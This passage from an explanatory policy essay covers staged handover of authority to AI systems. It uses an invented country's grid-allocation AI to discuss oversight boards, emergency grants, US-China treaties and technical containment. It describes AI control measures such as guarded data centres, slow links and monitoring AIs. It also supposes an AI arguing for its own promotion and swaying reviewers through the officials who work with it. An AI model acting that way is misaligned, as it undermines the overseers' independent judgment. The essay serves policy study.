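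Rivalry seems to have done more lasting damage to these rules than sudden emergencies, perhaps because rivalries often last longer. The panics of the nineteenth century and the pandemic led mostly to temporary suspensions, though some lasted years. Fear of Russia or China led to the German exemption and to the withdrawals from the INF and mine treaties, none of which has an end date. Similarly, AI companies paused after incidents but rewrote their policies in response to competition. This comparison rests on a handful of cases, and the wartime peg on American interest rates shows that an emergency can also last a long time.

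How much a government suffers for breaking a rule also depends on whether anyone has a reason to penalize it. Investors sold Turkey's currency as soon as they could because they stood to lose money. Germany's opposition had lawyers ready. The EU's fiscal limits had no such enforcer, since each finance minister judging a neighbour's deficit knew that their own country might need leniency the next year. If a board quietly lowered the standard for an AI that allocates electricity, investors would not respond by selling the currency. The people most likely to notice would be officials at the ministry that wanted the AI promoted, staff at the company that sold the system, and perhaps a few households that had lost power for 29 minutes.

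## Designing stage rules for AI that hold in a crisis

A board can quietly lower its standard without being challenged if everyone close enough to notice wants the AI promoted. An obvious remedy is to leave the decision to people who gain nothing from the promotion.

### Approval by people who did not ask for it

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how this could work if the US government took over AGI development. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project. At each checkpoint, the engineers would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The checkpoints would come before and after a model's main training, before the project starts using the model internally,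 and whenever someone wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. A checkpoint for wider access is much the same as a gate in a staged handover.

Requiring a supermajority makes a mistaken approval less likely. Suppose each member of a five-person board would wrongly approve an unfit AI 30 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. At least three members will approve it about 16 percent of the time, but at least four will do so only about 3 percent of the time. The stricter rule also blocks more fit systems. If each member approves a fit AI 90 percent of the time, a board that needs four votes rejects it about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for a board that needs three.

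If the members all read the same report, their mistakes will not be independent. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore set up a separate team whose only job is to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Its staff would not choose which models to train or how to respond to the risks, so they would have less reason to produce a convenient estimate.

In the invented country, a board like this could stop the energy minister from lowering a standard or starting a new system at stage 3. It could do little about officials at stage 2 who sign plans without reading them, unless it also inspected their work.

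Whoever appoints the members can weaken the board. One example Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model is the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to one party. A president could eventually fill three seats with allies, but they would still be one vote short if the rules required four. Another problem is that nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses are likely, but a board that hears every week about a rival's progress may settle for a weaker case.

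The same proposal would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. Keeping it halted would require a written justification within about an hour and more senior approval after that. This seems to put the burden on people who want to wait, but restarting after a pause would also need a supermajority of the board. The invented country could copy this by letting any dispatcher move the AI back a stage for an hour and requiring a board vote to restore its authority after a longer suspension.

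### Making each waiver harder than the last

A statute can require an AI to pass each stage before it gains more authority and still allow waivers in a crisis, provided that each renewal of a waiver needs more votes than the last. Ackerman's scale for emergencies, which rises from a bare majority to 80 percent, would suit these waivers fairly well. A minister would soon need her opponents' votes as well as her own party's to renew one.

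An ordinary statute cannot do this by itself, because a government that has 51 percent of the votes but needs 60 for a second waiver could pass a new law that cuts stage 2 from twelve months to five. The scale therefore needs constitutional protection, or at least a rule that a shorter schedule takes effect only after the next election. Germany's 17-day amendment suggests that the election matters more than the size of the majority.

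A rising majority can also be too strict, since at 80 percent a little over a fifth of the members can end a waiver that is saving lives. It also doesn't prevent a stage from being skipped when nobody has to request a waiver. If the supplier replaces the model under the same product name, parliament will not vote on it unless the statute treats the new model as a new system.

### Agreements between rivals

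No board or parliament can make another country wait. Two recent proposals try to bind the United States and China to the same pace. Both concern how capable AI becomes rather than how much authority a ministry gives it, but any agreement on stages would have to solve the same problem.

| | Draft treaty (2025) | *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No superintelligence until people can build it safely, possibly for decades | Superintelligence in about 2040 |
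| What each side verifies | Where AI chips are, what they do, and what researchers work on | Where AI chips are, what they do, and how companies train their models |
| Main limit | A fixed cap on the size of training runs | A cap on capability that both countries raise together |
| Response to a breakout | Diplomacy and sanctions, then stronger measures | Destruction of the data centres built since the deal |

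The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors.

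The treaty would also ban some research. Its drafters admit this is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, well below the level that requires approval. To keep restricting the same capability, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one in about two and a half years.

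Inspections can expose secret cheating, but they cannot stop a government from openly leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that a country that still had its chips might then build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If every country scrapped its chips and chip factories, starting again might take a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI. The treaty therefore postpones race pressure without removing it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

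Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published Plan A on 9 July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it the same day. The plan is a recommendation written as a story. The AI Futures Project says that, in the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement in which two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, then track down existing ones through sales records and data centres' heavy electricity use. Plan A estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them. The chips go into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies keep training models, but under a cap that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the companies stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to study how to make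 more powerful ones safe.

In the last stage of Plan A, around 2040, both countries' governments hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", if they are very certain that the AIs have the right values. This would include control of nuclear weapons, so that an AI could refuse to launch them for a leader attempting a coup. Elected and party leaders would still run ordinary policy. This last stage depends on evidence, since the pause can continue indefinitely if the safety problem remains unsolved.

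*AI 2040* still opposes waiting much longer than necessary, because arms agreements tend to collapse, and chips and methods improve until a dangerous project could fit in an ordinary laboratory. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5 percent of its chips might also build something decisive, though *AI 2040* expects this would take more than ten years. If a deal signed in 2029 had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 57 percent chance of lasting until 2040. In the waiting formula, w would mostly be this danger. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that a complete halt would be preferable if the deal were expected to be stable.

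### What happens if the deal breaks down

A long pause could make a later race worse. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the countries kept building data centres and the deal then failed, they would race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Under Plan A's "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other could easily seize them. Each country would then rather destroy its computers than lose them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also mentions the option of giving each country a kill switch for the other's data centres.

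Tom Davidson objects that the plan builds up "dry tinder", computing power that only regulation keeps out of the race. *Additional research for Plan A* takes the objection seriously and suggests a version that mainly limits the number of chips, which would also be easier to enforce. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building the extra data centres makes sense only if the benefits are large and both the inspections and the destruction are reliable.

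A different criticism, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute short of destruction. In one scene, American regulators want to ban a promising method that a Chinese company has found. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that either country would put much of its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. China might trigger the destruction simply because it depended less on AI than the United States did. There would also be no clear signal of a breach. Radar can detect a missile, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the conflicting opinions of an expert panel. Even radars and satellites raised false alarms during the Cold War, which makes this more worrying.

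Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include. He thought that openness and the threat of destruction would be a big improvement over the present even if governments had to improvise in each dispute, and said he would welcome a better procedure. That is a fair comparison with the present, but a government deciding whether to sign will also want to know how the first serious dispute would end.

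Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the United States and China would sign such a deal. Plan A attracts China by letting its companies catch up, which may make it unacceptable in Washington, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The people behind Plan A put the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo thinks that even with the plan there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

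The invented country and its neighbour could try a more modest arrangement. Each could let the other's inspectors check that an official still has to approve a plan before any switch moves, and give 90 days' notice before promoting its AI. If one side suspected a breach, it could demand an explanation within a day and an inspection within a week. It could promote its own AI early only if the breach was confirmed. This arrangement would provide some of the steps that Plan A lacks. The only threatened penalty would be the loss of the other side's restraint, so nobody would have to destroy a power grid to enforce it.

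### Letting AIs enforce the agreement

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo suggests that governments might hand off trust to AIs to make agreements hold. The United States and China might both want to respect each other's sovereignty forever, because otherwise they face an endless arms race. Neither can trust the other's future leaders to keep such a promise, but they might be able to trust AIs suitably trained or designed to keep it.

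If AIs could enforce the agreement, they would provide what Elster thinks a society usually lacks, something outside itself to keep it bound. But the AIs would first have to be shown to be trustworthy, which takes the long probation that the agreement was supposed to protect. A government under race pressure might appoint them early because it has no time to test them, and so skip the most important gate in order to protect the others.

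Plan A avoids the circle by having people, inspectors and hardware enforce the deal for about a decade, with AIs taking over enforcement only after the safety research has succeeded. So AI enforcement could make a successful agreement permanent, but it can't rescue a failing one. Each side would also need convincing evidence about an AI's values, which are much harder to inspect than a data center.

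### Limits on what the AI can reach

A technical limit keeps the AI from using authority it does not yet have. At stage 2, for example, the allocation system could send its plans to an official's screen, and they would reach the equipment only if she approved them. The system that plans fuel deliveries could have no connection to the hospital power supply. Then a waiver signed at midnight would not be enough to skip the stage, because engineers would still have to connect the two.

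Boards, votes and treaties restrain people, but a technical limit also restrains the AI, so it still offers some protection if the AI turns out to be untrustworthy. It is the main way to avoid handing over trust long before the statute provides for it, and it lowers H, the harm an unfit system could do.

Plan A relies heavily on such limits in the mid-2030s. As Alexander describes it, the expert-level AIs would work inside guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. Guards would search people entering or leaving. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people, while testers constantly looked for weaknesses. He does not think any of these measures would control a true superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one until researchers know how to make it safe.

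The most likely failure is that people remove the limit themselves, as an officer unknowingly did when he readied Patriot's launchers in 2003. A ministry could also connect an AI to the switches in an emergency and leave it connected afterwards, because disconnecting it takes work and nothing has gone wrong. A connection that expires every day unless two people from different institutions renew it would be safer. When it expires, the system should fall back to stage 2 rather than switch off, because a forgotten renewal could otherwise cause a blackout.

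These limits also don't restrict advice, so an AI system with no access to any controls can still influence a tired official who operates them all.

### An ice storm in the invented country

Suppose the allocation system is in the fifth month of stage 2 when an ice storm brings down transmission lines and leaves two million people without power. Conditions change every few minutes, but the system can't act on a plan until someone signs it. The minister wants the system to act on each plan immediately unless an official vetoes it, as it would at stage 3.

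An absolute ban would force her to keep signing. An unlimited waiver would let her suspend stage 2 for as long as she thought necessary. A bounded emergency grant would give the system some of the powers of stage 3 on these terms:

- The system may reroute power and send out mobile generators in the districts that have lost electricity. It may not disconnect hospitals or waterworks, drain reservoirs, or change its own access.
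- The grant ends after 14 days, when the connection to the switches closes automatically. Parliament can extend it by two weeks at a time, first by a bare majority and then by 60, 70 and 80 percent.
- A panel from the independent board begins a review within three days and can end the grant. Nobody from the ministry or the supplier sits on it.
- Time under the grant does not count towards stage 2. The system goes back with five months completed and seven still to do.

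The grant defers the missing seven months of evidence, while a waiver that nobody withdraws omits them, the same distinction drawn earlier for drug approvals.

Invented figures help compare the three rules. At the earlier values, five months without a fault lower the chance that the system is unfit from 10 percent to just over 6 percent. An unfit system with permanent wider authority would do 1,000 units of harm. In calm conditions, finishing stage 2 would leave the country about 18 units better off than promoting the system now, after subtracting the losses from waiting. During the blackout, each week at stage 2 loses an extra 10 units, of which the grant avoids 9. Because the grant is so narrow, an unfit system could do only about 30 units of harm in a fortnight, so the expected harm is about 2 units.

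The table shows each rule's extra loss compared with completing stage 2 in a year without a blackout.

| Rule | Four-week blackout | False alarm | Blackouts for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | 40 | 0 | 300 |
| Unlimited waiver, never withdrawn | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Bounded grant, extended as needed | 8 | 2 or less | About 100 |

In the four-week blackout, the ban does worst because people go without heating while officials review plans. The waiver restores power sooner, but the system then stays at stage 3 even though it hasn't finished its probation. A minister who withdrew the waiver promptly would get a much better result than the one in the table, but given the record of emergency powers, she has little reason to expect her successors to do the same.

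In the false-alarm case, a monitoring fault makes a working grid appear to have collapsed, and engineers find the mistake on the third day. The ban does best because nothing changes. Under the grant, the system has wider powers for three days, and the panel then ends them. Under the unlimited waiver, the order stays in force until someone cancels it. If the system performs well in the meantime, the country may skip seven months of testing because of a false alarm.

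A year of blackouts is the hardest case for the grant. The ban loses 300 because the system doesn't reach stage 3 for another seven months. Repeated grants lose about 100 and leave the system no closer to finishing stage 2. The waiver loses only 18, so on these assumptions the minister should promote the system at once.

But those assumptions may not hold, because a country that loses power for a year is probably at war, and a bad decision can do far more damage in wartime. If a permanently promoted but unfit system could do ten times as much harm, the waiver's loss would rise to about 300. The grant's loss would stay near 100, as long as the technical limits still kept the harm to 30 a fortnight.

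On the original figures, repeated grants become worse than permanent promotion after about nine weeks. By the ninth week, an extension also needs 80 percent of the vote. These dates agree partly by luck, since the figures are made up, but most long emergencies will reach a point where repeated grants are the worse option. When parliament reaches it, it should stop treating the emergency as temporary and redesign the trial for the new conditions. For example, officials could decide a random one in twenty of the less urgent cases without seeing the AI's answer. This would give the board back some of the comparison with human decisions that it lost when the system began to act first. Random assignment is possible in an emergency; during the COVID-19 pandemic, it settled within a few months whether hydroxychloroquine helped patients.

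### If the government breaks the rule anyway

A minister who faces a loss of 300 under an absolute ban will probably break the ban. Her order would be illegal and would have no end date, list of forbidden actions or reviewer. A legal way to act quickly gives her less reason to abandon the whole schedule.

It also gives her ministry less reason to train enough officials for a storm, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. The statute would do better to make passing a recent drill a condition of ordinary promotion than a condition of the grant, because hardly any parliament would refuse a grant while people were freezing. The ministry wants the promotion but can wait for it, so the board could carry out a threat to refuse it in a calm month.

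### If the grant becomes routine

Ice storms happen most winters. If the minister obtained six grants a year, the system would spend 84 days, or 23 percent of the year, with powers it had not earned. Each grant might be reasonable, and the public might stop noticing them.

A limit on total days, such as 60 in any twelve months, would help, as would Ackerman's rule that the required majority comes down only gradually. After two or three winters the storms are no longer a surprise, so the ministry should fix stage 2 itself by hiring more officials or letting one signature cover a group of similar plans. Routine use still seems a more likely failure than an open breach, because no single renewal looks important enough to fight over.

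### If the AI argues for its own promotion

By the time of a crisis, the AI may know more about the grid than anyone deciding about it, and may be better at explaining it. It could wear down their objections, as in Kokotajlo's story of the committee. To guard against a similar danger, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the person who carries out pause orders have no contact with the model while on duty, and that senior staff take turns in the role.

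The panel that reviews a grant of authority could follow the same principle. It could use the system's logs and measured results but not converse with the system, and the rules could bar the system from recommending its own promotion. A second AI from another supplier could check the system's claims, although this check would be less independent if both suppliers trained their models in similar ways.

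This protection has two weaknesses. The panel would lose access to what may be the best-informed adviser in the country, and the adviser may be right. The AI could also influence the panel without speaking to it, because the officials who testify will have worked with the system for months, and some will sincerely repeat its arguments as their own. This problem is awkward for Plan A, which expresses the hope that trustworthy AI advisers will help persuade voters and politicians to adopt good policies. That could work well if people had already established that the advisers were trustworthy, but until then nobody could easily tell good advice from skilful advocacy.

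### If nobody can take the authority back

Every temporary grant depends on officials being able to resume their old work when it ends. They can after two weeks, but after several years at stage 3 or 4, the ministry may not have enough people who can run the grid, even if it still has a control room and a list of dispatchers. If a tenth of the remaining experienced staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, 41 percent will be gone in five years.

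The people who stay can lose skill as well. Reviewing a plan is easier than making one, and dispatchers learn to judge plans partly by making some under pressure. The AI will probably take over the difficult decisions early, because it helps most with those, but dispatchers learned the job by making them. Their reviews may still sound competent as their skill declines, and good results from the AI make it look wasteful to maintain the dispatchers' own skills.

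Officials could keep those skills in use by running part of the grid without the system for a week twice a year, and the board could publish how they did. The ministry needs to know whether anyone can replace the AI before it starts to distrust the system. Some customers would get slightly worse service during those weeks, and performance pressure would make the exercise easy to cut. If the staff failed, the board should move the system back a stage until they could pass.

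Plan A faces a larger version of this difficulty. In its story, AIs do so much of the work by the mid-2030s that only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs. Destroying the new data centres would slow a renewed race to superintelligence, but it would also remove many of the systems that produce people's food and medicine. The threat to destroy the AIs would become less believable as they became more useful, unless enough people had stayed practised at doing without them.
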